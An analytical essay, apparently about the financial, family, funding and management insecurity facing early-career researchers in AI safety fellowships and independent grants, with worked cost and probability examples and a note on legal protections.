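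When a parent takes a twelve-week fellowship in another city, a partner with a job can ask for unpaid leave, work remotely from the new city, or stay behind and look after the children alone. Staying behind is probably the most realistic choice for many couples, but a single parent doesn't have that option. If the fellow comes to the US on a J-1 visa, a spouse on the accompanying J-2 visa needs a separate work permit to take a local job, and the permit may take longer to arrive than the fellowship lasts.

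Childcare is difficult to arrange at short notice. MATS fellows have about ten weeks between the offer and the January start to find a nursery place for a twelve-week stay. Fred Hutch advises scientists to join waiting lists as early as possible, and a nursery with a long list has little reason to favour a child who will leave in April. For school-age children, the programme's dates matter more. The MATS autumn programme, from 28 September to 4 December, falls entirely in term time. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance in London, ran its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* from 8 June to 28 August, so roughly the last five weeks fell in the English school holidays.

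Most families would also pay for two homes at once. MATS and Constellation's Visiting Fellowship house their fellows, but neither programme's published terms mention a partner or children. Constellation does not list housing among Astra's benefits. Suppose a fellow on Astra's $8,400 a month keeps paying $1,500 for her home elsewhere, rents a family flat in Berkeley for $3,500 and pays $2,500 for a nursery. These prices are assumed, but not extravagant. She would have $900 a month left before tax and food. A fellow without children who sublets his flat and takes a room for $1,500 would have $6,900 left on the same stipend.

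London stipends leave less money for this. GovAI paid £12,000 for three months, and LASR Labs offers £15,000 for thirteen weeks from January 2027. Pivotal Research offered £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, for nine weeks in 2026, plus £2,000 towards housing for people from outside London. The housing money comes to about £220 a week, which might cover a room but is unlikely to cover a flat for four.

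Visas make the flexible arrangements harder to use. In exceptional cases, MATS lets strong candidates with other major responsibilities work 20 hours a week for a proportional stipend, but not if they need a US J-1 visa. A parent from abroad who wants to work part-time must therefore work remotely or from London, where MATS gives no visa support. GovAI can sponsor a three-month temporary work visa. Berkeley Lab's *Quick Guide to Hiring/Hosting International Scholars* requires J-1 visitors to show funds of $1,600 for themselves, $600 for a spouse and $300 for each child, and the amounts for family members look low. Even if those are monthly sums, $300 would pay for only a few days of the nursery in the example above.

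Some programmes are flexible about where or when people work. MATS largely lets mentors decide whether to allow remote work, and it mentions family obligations as a reason to allow it. Visiting fellows at Constellation choose their own hours and need to come in only about three days a week, although they cannot take part remotely. Anthropic (2026) accepts remote fellows, which makes its programme one of the easier ones for a parent who already has the right to work. A mother in Manchester could do the whole four months from home, but she would miss much of the daily contact with other researchers, which both MATS and Constellation regard as a main benefit of attending in person.

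### A parent who changed career

Cameron Holmes had spent more than ten years building software in finance and had two young daughters when he decided to move into AI safety. In January 2025 he became a research manager at MATS in London. An Effective Altruism Forum profile, *Cameron Holmes*, describes 18 months of preparation, much of it in the evenings after a full-time job. At one point he had applied to ten things without getting an interview.

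He took a substantial pay cut to make the move, but he and his wife had agreed beforehand on the minimum income the family needed. Several months into the job he was much happier, and he had more free time because he was no longer doing AI safety work on top of another job. He gives much of the credit to his wife, who supported him while he studied although she was not especially interested in effective altruism.

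He refused to consider short posts because his family needed stability, which "ruled out short-term or grant-based roles", so his success is not evidence that such posts suit parents. He now helps supervise people on fellowships that he would probably have had to turn down himself. A parent with less savings or a partner who worked nights might have followed the same plan and given up after the tenth application, but forums rarely publish profiles of people who gave up.

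### What happens to scientists who want children

University science has relied on temporary research posts for much longer than AI safety has, so it offers a comparison. Postdoctoral researchers, or postdocs, work in fixed-term posts after finishing a doctorate, often hoping for a permanent one. Fred Hutch reports that in a 2011 study from the University of California, Berkeley, 28% of female postdocs and 17% of male postdocs changed their career goals because they planned to have children. The study also found that tenured men in science were close to 50% more likely than tenured women to have children.

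The first result is more useful here because it concerns people planning for children they had not yet had. If it is right, some of the effect of insecure posts comes before anyone asks for leave, and a funder that counts leave requests would miss it. Plans for children also affected about one man in six, so this is not only a problem for women. However, the figures describe people's goals and don't show how many left. Some of these postdocs may have changed their minds again, or moved to research jobs outside universities that they liked better.

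The finding about tenured staff is harder to interpret, because women with children may have left before tenure, or the women who stayed may have had fewer children than they wanted. Karen Peterson, who ran scientific career development at Fred Hutch, described the second pattern, in which people wait for a permanent job before starting a family: "So you delay and you delay — and then it's too late."

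AI safety fellows would recognize much of what the Seattle scientists described. Alexandre Neves, a postdoc with two children, called himself an "itinerant scientist" and pointed out that researchers who move for work rarely have relatives nearby to help with the children. Fellows move more often than postdocs and for shorter periods, so this problem could be worse in AI safety.

The work itself is easier to fit around a family, though. Sujatha Jagannathan, who studied muscular dystrophy in human cells, could lose six days of an experiment if her daughter fell ill on the last day. Most AI safety research happens on a computer, and a training run can continue while a researcher collects a child from nursery. The Seattle scientists thought that colleagues who worked mainly on computers had an easier time. Not everyone in AI safety needs to spend years on a doctorate and a postdoc first, so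 some people can reach a permanent job younger. Some fellowships, such as Astra, also pay well by the standards of scientific training, where low pay was one of the main complaints.

Some of these differences would probably make the figures for AI safety higher and others lower, so 28% and 17% can't serve as estimates for the field. They do make it plausible that a fair number of people rule out short posts years before they have a child. Large institutions also have more ways to help parents. Fred Hutch had its own nursery and paid postdocs an income-based childcare subsidy, which an organisation with five staff would struggle to match.

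## Unpaid time before the first post and between grants

Getting a first post in AI safety usually takes months of unpaid study, volunteering and applications, and more unpaid months can follow whenever a grant runs out. How long someone can keep trying therefore depends on their money as well as their ability.

### What an application costs

Suppose each application takes 20 hours and has a 3% chance of success. One acceptance then takes about 33 applications on average, or 667 hours, nearly 17 weeks of full-time work. Somebody with a job and ten spare hours a week would need about 15 months. The time needed would also depend heavily on luck, since half of applicants would succeed within 23 applications, but more than a third would still be unsuccessful after 33, and one in ten would need at least 76.

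The 20 hours are realistic for a strong application to a demanding programme. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged the time spent on seven applications. MATS took 22 hours, including 13 on questions from individual mentors, and Astra took 17.5, including a five-hour research assessment. SPAR took nine hours and ERA, another research fellowship, took 3.5. The seven applications took about 60 hours in total and led to offers from SPAR, Astra and ERA, or about 20 hours per offer.

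Most applications take less time than those to MATS and Astra. Pivotal Research estimates in *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* that its own takes two to four hours. At three hours per application and a 3.5% chance of success, that averages about 86 hours per acceptance. Many applicants also never reach the longer stages. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS received 2,203 applications, invited 519 people to a work test or interview and made 126 offers, a rate of 5.7% (*How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2026). The rate was 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

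The bigger problem with the 667-hour figure is the assumption that everyone has the same chance each time. yeedrag had a first-author conference paper, an internship spent attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, and two enthusiastic referees. Having applied before may also help. Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants as candidates for an offer, compared with 6.2% of first-timers, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). But people who came close the first time are probably more likely to reapply, so the gap doesn't prove that practice helps.

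A commenter on Pivotal's post suspected that a few applicants have a very good chance and most have almost none. If so, the average time to be accepted is more than 667 hours. For example, if a tenth of applicants had a 21% chance each time and everyone else had 1%, the overall acceptance rate would still be 3%, but the strong tenth would need about 95 hours on average to be accepted and the others would need 2,000. An outsider can't easily tell which group they are in, and finding out by applying takes time.

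Application results are also correlated across programmes. Programmes look for similar things, and Astra even accepts the coding test and references from a MATS application, so the same people tend to get several offers or none. Selection is also noisy. SPAR first rejected yeedrag from every project, and yeedrag got a place only after two surprised mentors got in touch and yeedrag contacted Kairos. MATS (2026) found that the contents of an application explain at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on its coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards.

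With that much noise, it often makes sense to reapply, and about a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS had applied before. Of the kinds of reference MATS examined, those from AI safety organisations were most closely associated with selection. Newcomers can get one by volunteering or joining an unpaid programme, if they can afford to work without pay.

Pivotal's post includes a calculator for deciding whether to apply. It multiplies the chance of acceptance by the net gain from the fellowship, subtracts the value of the hours spent applying, and adds £10 for what the applicant learns. In one example, an early-career professional has a 10% chance of acceptance. The fellowship pays £7,500 and brings other benefits that this person values at £10,000, but it means giving up £16,000 in salary, so the net gain is £1,500. Multiplying that by the 10% chance gives £150. Subtracting £180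 for three hours at £60 an hour and adding the £10 for learning leaves an expected loss of £20.

The other example is an undergraduate with a 2% chance, who gives up £3,000 of part-time pay and values time at £20 an hour. The calculator shows a gain of about £180. It therefore favours applying for the weaker candidate but not for the stronger one, because the undergraduate has less to lose. Pivotal concedes in its post that the calculator counts every pound equally, although a lower income means saving less this year for one person and missing the rent for another.

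### Who can afford to keep trying

People in mid-career often have the most to lose. Eighteen experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 described their attempts to move into AI safety. They had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as law, government, health care and technology. Most had put hundreds of hours into courses, applications, conferences and mentoring. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a post managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another spent nights and weekends building tools for evaluating AI systems, without pay.

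At least three candidates had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. Three had won paid fellowships or grants for changing career. Seven felt they could no longer keep investing in the move, and money was only part of the reason, since many candidates also had no idea whether they stood a chance. Three said they could afford the attempt but knew others who couldn't.

Most of these people came forward after an earlier article about the same difficulties, so frustrated people are probably over-represented. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had found work from those still looking. On the other hand, anyone who couldn't afford to start would hardly appear in the sample.

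Employers' accounts make the candidates' complaints easier to believe. One organisation had 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people in a round who looked ready to advance immediately. If 500 candidates each spend four hours applying for one post, the 499 who don't get it spend 1,996 hours in total.

In 2022, before these interviews, a Belarusian living in Britain who had worked for several effective altruist organisations argued that unpaid work keeps people out of the movement generally. She said that its jobs are hard to get and that volunteering makes it easier to get a first one, but that most people in the world depend on their wages and can't work unpaid. She concluded that organisations that recruit this way will hire mainly people who have other money to live on, and will make worse decisions because they know too little about the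 lives of the people they want to help.

She also said that for a parent with fixed working hours, a five-hour unpaid test means losing wages or paying a childminder. She added that confident applicants ask for payment and sometimes get it, while others do the same work for nothing because they are afraid that asking would lose them the chance.

A reader replied that organisations may use volunteers because they are short of money, not because they fail to understand poorer applicants, and that it was unclear how common the practice was. The second point is fair and still applies here. The first is about motives, which don't affect whether a volunteer can pay rent. Her claim about decisions is harder to assess, because it needs evidence that teams with more varied backgrounds choose better projects in AI safety.

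Someone trying to enter the field might spend ten hours a week on SPAR for three months, about 130 hours, and then yeedrag's 60 hours on applications. At $25 an hour, the bottom of the range Kairos advertises for contractors, those 190 hours are worth roughly $4,750. Someone who would otherwise have worked paid shifts loses that whole amount and may still have no offer, while a student who would have spent the evenings with friends gives up no income.

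### Three years on one-year grants

Funding remains uncertain after the first grant. An independent researcher who has a one-year grant and wants to work for three years needs two one-year renewals. If each has a 70% chance and the decisions are independent, the chance of three unbroken years is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

There seems to be no public figure for how often funders renew personal grants, so the 70% is a guess. The closest evidence comes from fellowship extensions. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for its four-month extension in 2024, or 72%. Pivotal accepted about 90% in a recent cohort (Pivotal, 2026). The chance of two renewals in a row would be 52% at the MATS rate and 81% at Pivotal's. But both programmes were judging people they had already worked with for weeks. The MATS fellows also had to find outside funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or the large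 grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

A researcher who is refused a grant usually faces a gap in funding. If she needs two months to get a better result and write a new proposal, and the fund takes three months to decide, the gap lasts five months. Living in Berkeley on $3,000 a month, not counting health insurance, she needs $15,000 to get through it.

If every refusal leads to one such gap and then to a new grant, she has a 49% chance of no gap, a 42% chance of one and a 9% chance of two. The average cost over the three years is $9,000, but she can't plan around that average. Savings of $9,000 would be more than she needs if both renewals come through, and would run out after three months if one doesn't.

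The healthy 25-year-old in the earlier Berkeley example had $38,290 left from a $50,000 grant after tax and health insurance. If she spent $3,000 a month, she would save $2,290 a year and need about six and a half years to save $15,000, which would cover five months of spending.

A fellowship that provides housing makes it easier to save. MATS (2026) pays about $11,500 before tax over its ten-week autumn programme and covers housing and meals. A fellow who saved half would leave with about $5,750, less than two months' living costs in Berkeley. Longer grants would reduce the number of renewals, but they wouldn't help anyone through the unpaid time before a first post.

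### Two researchers with the same record

Nadia and Ruth are hypothetical researchers of equal ability. Each has a year of work behind her and $5,000 in savings. In December, each reaches the end of her grant and has an application turned down. Nadia's parents can lend her $10,000, but Ruth's can't, and Ruth also pays $400 a month towards her debts.

Nadia spends the next five months improving her paper and gets a new grant in June. Ruth needs $3,400 a month, so her savings run out in mid-February and she takes a software job. She can still apply again, but she will be finishing her paper at night, and if the fund approves her application, she must decide whether to leave a salaried job for another twelve months of funding.

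Suppose every application Nadia or Ruth makes has a 70% chance of success, including second attempts. Nadia can try again after one refusal at each renewal, so her chance of having to leave at each is 9%. Her chance of getting past both renewals is 0.91 × 0.91, or 83%. Ruth leaves after any refusal, so her chance is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

If 100 people like each of them started out, 83 of those with family money and 49 of those like Ruth would still be in research after both renewals. People with family money would then make up 63% of those remaining, up from half at the start, even though they were no better at the work. This is a selection effect, meaning that the conditions of the work create a difference between those who stay and those who leave. The model overstates this difference if many people like Ruth come back later. It also starts after both women have got through the unpaid months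 before a first post, when Ruth would have been less likely to last.

A funder could easily misread this, because Nadia has a finished paper and no obvious break in her commitment, while Ruth appears to have left for industry.

### Where fellows go next

There is little public data on what people do after a fellowship. The largest collection covers 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. Of these people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards, with some doing both. A fifth of ERA's alumni went on to another fellowship, compared with 6.9% of those from MATS.

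The person who compiled the profiles guessed that they cover between a third and half of all alumni. People who have left the field may well have dropped the fellowship from their profile, and people are less likely to list the less competitive programmes. Some of the 647 were still on their fellowship, so they had not had time to do another. For these reasons, the 11.1% figure is more likely to be too low than too high. A quick check of the same data suggested that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, but it relied partly on AI tools and on one person's judgement of which jobs count.

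A much smaller follow-up gives a better idea of how people were living. MATS contacted the 36 fellows of its 2024 extension about five months after it ended, and 18 answered. Six were doing independent research, four were taking PhDs and three had no paid work. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety. Between one and three had joined established organisations, depending on how MATS counted. Most had hoped for a job at a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to get one and did.

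Three out of 18 is 17%, but with so few answers the true rate for similar fellows could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 41%. The 18 who didn't answer may have been doing better or worse. MATS was worried about the three and attributed their situation partly to its own failure to prepare them for life after the programme, as well as to the shortage of posts and weak backup plans. At Berkeley prices, each would have needed about $15,000 to cover living costs for those months.

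Near the end of the extension, 16 fellows answered a survey sent mostly to those based in London, and between 30% and 50% of them raised worries about funding and stability. A broader 2024 survey of MATS alumni is slightly more encouraging, since 54% had applied for a job after the programme and got past the first round of interviews. The other 46% may include people who were happily doing a PhD or living on a grant and hadn't applied for anything.

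### The comparison with postdoctoral work

In a 2026 debate about mental health in AI safety, one contributor argued that early careers in the field resemble those of postdocs. In both, many people compete for few stable posts, live on temporary funding and must prove themselves again each time it runs out. AI safety careers might be even less stable, because many fellowships last about three months, while a postdoc's contract usually lasts a year or more. On this view, the 80% of alumni who stay in the field may mostly be moving from one temporary position to the next.

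The profiles show that 11.1% of fellows went on to another fellowship, which suggests that few people move from fellowship to fellowship for years. Even if the true figure were twice as high, nearly four fifths of fellows would not have done another. But a researcher on her third personal grant may appear in the data as someone who did one fellowship and stopped. We therefore can't tell from the profiles how many people live on repeated grants, which matters more to the comparison than how many do repeated fellowships.

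The MATS follow-up only partly fits the comparison. A third of those who answered were independent researchers, which is roughly the pattern the contributor described. Four others had gone into PhDs, which are also temporary but normally last for years.

The data on postdocs is better. The European Union funds researchers through its Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships and surveys them when they finish and again two years later. Right after the fellowship, 79% of its postdoctoral fellows had found work and 10% were unemployed, according to EOC's *MSCA end-of-fellowship surveys show high satisfaction with the programme*. Most of the rest were on leave, taking a break or not working for other personal reasons. Two years later, only 1% were unemployed.

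Three of the 18 MATS fellows (17%) were out of work after five months. At the European rate, about two would have been, and a difference of one person is too small to be meaningful. The European fellows also had doctorates and had won places in a competitive scheme, and many of their jobs may have been further temporary contracts. The fall from 10% to 1% still suggests that most of these gaps end, but it doesn't show how many people in AI safety can wait that long.

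The comparison with postdocs is strongest on how often people must reapply. After her MATS offer, the engineer from Warsaw needs an extension, a first personal grant and a renewal within about two years. If each application has a 70% chance of success, she has a 34% chance of getting all three without a break. A postdoc with a two-year contract doesn't have to wait for any such decision during that time.

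### Whether one grant leads to the next

The calculations above assume that each renewal is independent of earlier ones. In Wagner's 2022 forum thread, Steven Byrnes argued that this was too gloomy, because a researcher who gets a grant one year should be a stronger candidate the next, with another year of relevant experience and better connections. Ordinary jobs aren't secure either, because start-ups fail and large companies lay people off. Security comes from having skills that someone will pay for, and a researcher whose grant ends can return to their previous kind of work.

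Byrnes had reason to be confident, because he had kept his old job until his first one-year grant was final, and every renewal had arrived well before the previous grant ran out. He pointed out that this was a sample of one.

Linch Zhang agreed with much of this but thought it didn't hold for first grants. Funders often make a first grant to find out whether someone suits the work, which can be worthwhile even if the person has only a 20% chance of turning out to be exceptional. On that reasoning, a funder can be right to make the grant and still be right not to renew it. Zhang strongly advised people on grants of three months or a year not to assume their funding was as secure as a normal job, unless the funder had told them it was.

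The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Suppose a funder renews only the one in five recipients who prove exceptional, then renews nine in ten of those the following year. A new recipient has an 18% chance of three years of continuous funding, while someone already renewed once has a 90% chance of the next renewal. Byrnes, writing after several grants, was in the second group. The real numbers are unknown and probably less extreme, but people are likely to be at most risk of losing funding at the first renewal, when they have had the least time to save.

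Zhang also agreed with Byrnes about marketable skills, and thought most independent researchers in the movement had reasonable options outside it. That seems right for a machine-learning engineer, but less obviously so for someone who spent two years running fellowships or writing about AI policy. Even an engineer needs money for the weeks it takes to find a job.

### When FTX failed

Byrnes's one exception to his optimism was that a grant would be a poor guide to the next if funding for the whole cause got worse. In August 2022, three months before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy, he thought this was unlikely in the near future.

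Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors. His foundations had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to research on subjects including AI and pandemic defence, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a report in *Science*. One of them, the FTX Future Fund, had opened only that February. People who had planned their year around a Future Fund grant suddenly had to look for other money.

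Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grant recipients working on AI risk, biosecurity and building the community around them. It promised no funding and intended to judge them by the same standard as its other applicants in these areas. This was reasonable for the funder, but recipients who had already passed one selection had to pass another at short notice. AI safety researchers could also apply that autumn for microgrants of up to $2,000 each, from a total of $6,000. The largest grant would last about 20 days at $3,000 a month.

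The collapse also shows why it is risky to assume that refusals are independent. If ten recipients each have an independent 30% chance of losing their funding, the chance that all ten lose it is about six in a million. If all ten depend on one donor, it is the chance that the donor fails. The usual ways of coping also become less useful. A friend who might have lent someone two months' rent may have lost a grant from the same fund, and a small organisation that might have hired them may be short of money itself. The remaining funders probably also receive more applications than usual, which makes funding harder to get even for people who never had any FTX money.

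The Long-Term Future Fund is closing in 2026 because its managers decided to step back, according to *Closing the LTFF*. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund is also closing, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

The organisation behind the Long-Term Future Fund has opened a successor with full-time staff, which still funds individuals and typically grants between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. EA Funds also expects much more philanthropic money to arrive soon. But the new fund concentrates on early-stage work and new projects, which may suit a first-time applicant better than someone seeking a fourth year of funding for the same research. Some of the old fund's managers will continue making grants part-time elsewhere, so researchers with a good record may still find a grantmaker who knows their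 work.

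## Working without a manager or a personnel department

A researcher who gets her grant renewed has money for another year, but she still has no boss. For some people that is much of the appeal. It also leaves nobody responsible for the ordinary things that a competent manager does for a junior employee:

- deciding which of several possible projects matters most, and when to drop one
- reading drafts and pointing out mistakes while there is time to fix them
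- noticing that someone works every weekend, and giving them less to do
- telling future employers and funders, from direct knowledge, that the person is good
- finding someone to take over during an illness or a holiday

Larger employers also have a personnel department, which handles contracts and leave and can hear a complaint about the manager.

Some of the support a manager would provide takes little time. In 2023 the fellowship ERA gave each fellow a mentor who knew the subject and a research manager who handled planning and personal support. Each week, the research manager spent an hour in meetings with each fellow, half an hour preparing, and up to three hours on feedback, career advice and informal conversation. Including planning beforehand and comments on the final work, this came to 18 to 52 hours per fellow over ten weeks. In *About my Job*, Cameron Holmes, a research manager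 at MATS, gives almost the same weekly minimum, with a half-hour meeting and about an hour of follow-up for each fellow.

An independent researcher who wanted an hour and a half of somebody's time each week would need 69 hours over a 46-week year. Unless her grant paid for those hours, she would have to ask for them as a favour.

### Finding help through personal contacts

Hobbhahn, who did AI safety research alongside a PhD, describes in *Some advice on independent research* how a project typically goes without a supervisor. A funder approves a plausible proposal, and the researcher makes some progress and then gets stuck. She narrows the project, finds it is still too ambitious, and narrows it again. When the grant runs out, she publishes something unfinished and feels dissatisfied. A good supervisor might have told her in the second week that the project was too big.

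Hobbhahn advises writing a plan of two or three pages, showing it to someone more senior early on, looking for collaborators and committing to publish the result, even a negative one. The researcher has to arrange all of this herself. He also points out that organisations usually want to hire anyone who can already set an agenda and judge their own work. People who can't do that yet need supervision most, and a personal grant doesn't provide it.

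He suggests sending the plan to people met at effective altruism conferences or known from their writing. This can work anywhere but is much easier in Berkeley, London or Oxford, where a newcomer can meet the same people at lunch and ask a question too small for an email. After nine months at MATS, the engineer from Warsaw will probably know plenty of people to ask, while someone who has only taken an evening course may not know anyone.

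In a survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or hoped to, respondents rated lack of mentorship a moderate obstacle, almost as serious as the lack of well-paid local jobs. In the older *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, Adam Shimi, then mentor coordinator at AI Safety Camp, said that funding was hard to get without personal recommendations. He proposed a centre in the European Union that could help funders assess people outside the British and American social circle.

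A recommendation is probably the hardest part of a manager's work to replace, because only someone who has worked with the researcher can give a useful one. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They had too few senior staff to train many newcomers, and they relied above all on references from people they trusted. Hiring managers gave little weight to academic references unless they knew the referee, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

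Selection data from summer 2026 shows a similar pattern. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation as candidates for an offer, compared with 7.2% of those without one and 4.4% of those with a referee from an industry other than AI. Experience probably explains much of the difference, because people with AI safety referees have usually worked in AI safety. Among applicants for empirical research who reached the last stage, having an AI safety referee predicted selection only slightly better than chance. Still, a career changer whose best reference comes from a bank seems to start at a disadvantage.

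*EA is too reliant on personal connections* argues that relying on personal connections makes effective altruism less diverse in language, geography, ethnicity and skills. That seems plausible, though nobody has measured the size of the effect in AI safety. Some funders have tried to avoid this reliance. The Long-Term Future Fund once chose its managers partly so that their networks wouldn't overlap, and only one of them lived full-time in the San Francisco Bay Area.

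### Unclear expectations and burnout

Sharing a building with experienced people doesn't guarantee good management. In 2026 a participant in the Generator Residency, a summer programme at Constellation, wrote that several residents were surprised by basic problems in working with senior colleagues. Expectations were unclear, communication could be poor, and some colleagues who were excellent in a crisis were much less reliable about finishing tasks that weren't urgent.

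Such lapses matter more in a short post. A junior researcher who spends a week unsure what her supervisor wants loses about 2% of a year in a permanent job, but 8% of a twelve-week fellowship. The account is one person's impression of one summer, and its author wasn't confident that the problems were widespread.

The same resident saw a fair amount of burnout. One person arrived well connected and nearly certain of moving into AI safety, but burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. The burnout seemed to come from more than workload. This person already found it hard to separate work from the rest of life, and in the Bay Area colleagues, housemates and friends all talked about AI.

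The best-known figures on burnout come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement organisation Clearer Thinking, described on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Of the respondents, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported some burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Just over half said that psychological challenges at least moderately hurt their productivity, although few appeared to have an anxiety or depressive disorder. About a third reported loneliness or isolation, according to *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*.

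These numbers are very uncertain. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and Rodriguez (2026), who conducted the interview, gives the total as about 80. With 80 answers, the true burnout rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 70%, allowing for chance alone. The sample was also self-selected, since Clearer Thinking invited anyone who had ever worked on AI safety or on other problems such as climate change, global health and animal welfare. People with psychological difficulties were probably more willing to answer questions about them, although the most exhausted may not have responded.

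Clearer Thinking doesn't seem to have published a fuller written report. The public figures don't separate AI safety from other causes, or employees from people on grants, so they can't show whether having a manager makes burnout less likely.

It is also unclear how much of the strain comes from the subject itself. A senior programme manager told the Generator resident that people who think their work reduces the risk of human extinction always have a reason to keep going. A good manager could limit their hours but couldn't remove that reason. But in a 2020 *Nature* survey of more than 7,600 postdocs, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Most of them weren't trying to prevent extinction, so temporary contracts, long hours and competition may be enough to produce figures like these. Most universities have personnel departments, so having one evidently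 doesn't solve the problem.

### Who has legal protection

When a colleague or supervisor behaves badly, a worker's legal position depends on the country, the contract and, in the US, the number of employees. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination and harassment at work, applies to employers with at least 15 employees. The federal law on disability discrimination has the same threshold, and the law on age discrimination applies to employers with at least 20 employees. These laws don't protect genuine contractors, who also don't count towards the thresholds, so a group with ten employees and twenty contractors is exempt from all three. An older federal law against race discrimination in contracts covers contractors too and applies to employers of any size.

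California's main employment law goes further, banning discrimination by employers with at least five employees and harassment by employers with at least one. Its harassment rules also protect contractors, volunteers and unpaid interns.

The UK's Equality Act 2010 applies to employers of any size. It covers employees and many self-employed people who must do the work personally, but usually not people who run an independent business with the organisation as a client. It also applies to providers of vocational training, so it probably covers a fellowship in London.

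| Position | US federal law | California employment law | UK Equality Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee in a group of four | Mainly race discrimination | Harassment | Discrimination and harassment |
| Employee in a group of ten | Mainly race discrimination | Discrimination and harassment | Discrimination and harassment |
| Contractor for a group of ten | Race discrimination | Harassment | Often both |
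| Independent researcher on a grant | Race discrimination, if the grant counts as a contract | Usually none | Unclear |

Many AI safety groups are too small for most federal employment protections to cover their staff, unless the group belongs to a larger institution. Independent researchers are the least protected because they have no employer to bring a claim against. A California law covers sexual harassment in professional relationships outside employment and lists investors as an example, so it may also apply to grantmakers. A researcher would have to go to court to find out.

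### Why people may not complain

Most people with a grievance want the behaviour to stop and don't want to sue. In a large organisation they can go to the personnel department, which works for the employer but is separate from the person they are complaining about. In a group of four, the only person to tell may be the founder, and the complaint may be about the founder. Even MATS, one of the larger organisations in the field, was advertising for a *Head of People* (2026) in May, although it may have been replacing someone.

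Suppose a researcher's former mentor keeps commenting on her looks during seminars. He is her only referee from an AI safety organisation, and one of his friends assesses grants. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants, so she can't easily apply to people who don't know him. If she thinks a complaint would lower her chance of renewing a $50,000 grant from 70% to 50%, complaining costs her $10,000 in expected income.

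She may be wrong. The friend might withdraw from the decision, or believe her and support her. But she can't find out beforehand, and if the fund turns her down without giving reasons, she won't know why. US and British law forbids employers to punish staff for making a discrimination complaint, but it is much harder to prove that a referee wrote a lukewarm letter because of one, or that a grantmaker had heard she was difficult.

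Friendship makes it harder to speak up even about smaller matters. *EA is too reliant on personal connections* says that people are slower to notice faults in the views of those they like, and feel social pressure not to mention the faults they do notice. It cites a forum user who created a separate persona for writing criticism. If people need a separate persona to criticise an argument, they may well keep quiet about a mentor's behaviour.

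There seem to be no public figures on how often people in AI safety experience harassment or decide not to report it. The nearest comparison is from animal advocacy, where Scarlet Spark's *When Advocates Thrive* reports that 91% of 202 people surveyed at 87 organisations felt safe from bullying and harassment. This is fairly reassuring about charities with a similar culture, but it is weak evidence about people who work outside any organisation.

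### The attractions of having no boss

Employers can leave a lot of management undone. In the same survey, only 31% of respondents found their workload manageable, and 21% said that someone could cover for them if they suddenly couldn't work. Many employees apparently have no more cover than an independent researcher does.

Some managers do harm. *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders* relays an account of a technical manager in London who asks the team to write down each morning what they will achieve that day and report again in the evening. Team members must also prepare slides for their weekly one-to-one meetings. A researcher on that team might reasonably prefer to work on a grant without a manager.

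Large organisations have problems too. Internal limits on staff numbers prevented some of those in the MATS interviews from hiring people they clearly had the capacity to supervise. A doctoral student can also depend on one supervisor's goodwill for years, while a fellow can leave a bad mentor after twelve weeks, though perhaps without a reference.

Hobbhahn describes people with good reasons to stay independent. Some have a research agenda that no existing group wants to pursue, and others want to live in a particular place or work less than full-time to see their families. He thinks some people excel when working independently, while others get almost nothing done. Independence therefore probably suits people who already have research experience and contacts better than people in their first year.

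Working for an established employer can also help people who later leave the field. In *I'm glad I joined an experienced 20 person organization*, a worker in the effective altruism movement expects employers outside it to understand this experience more easily than independent projects funded by grants.

### What research managers add

Research managers are the field's most direct attempt to give fellows some of what a good employer provides. At MATS they help fellows set weekly goals, ask about their well-being, comment on drafts and introduce them to collaborators. Holmes also helped fellows apply for jobs and grants and practised interviews with them. He found that he could often help without understanding the technical work in depth, by asking about priorities and doubts. Organisations can therefore recruit research managers from other professions. He had to make an effort to be critical,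 because too much encouragement early on can leave a fellow running uninformative experiments.

ERA's fellows rated their research managers highly in an anonymous survey. They valued quick feedback, introductions and having someone to talk to about their doubts, including the fear that they didn't deserve their place. Some thought the managers were too junior, and one felt their manager wasn't very invested in the project. ERA acknowledged that the more critical fellows may not have answered.

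A fellow can also tell a research manager about trouble with a mentor, and the manager can raise it on the fellow's behalf. This isn't an independent complaints procedure, because the manager and the mentor both work with the same programme, which needs to keep its mentors. ERA noted that research managers on a fellowship of 8 to 12 weeks have less time than ordinary managers to support someone's long-term growth. The weekly meetings usually end with the programme, when the fellow starts working alone.

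## Who is in the field, and how much job insecurity explains

Nobody has published a census of people in AI safety. The available figures come from one survey of researchers, the records of a few training programmes, and a large survey of people in effective altruism, a movement from which the field recruits heavily. These sources cover gender fairly well and age roughly. They contain almost nothing on parenthood or class, which seem most likely to affect whether someone can take insecure work.

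### Gender

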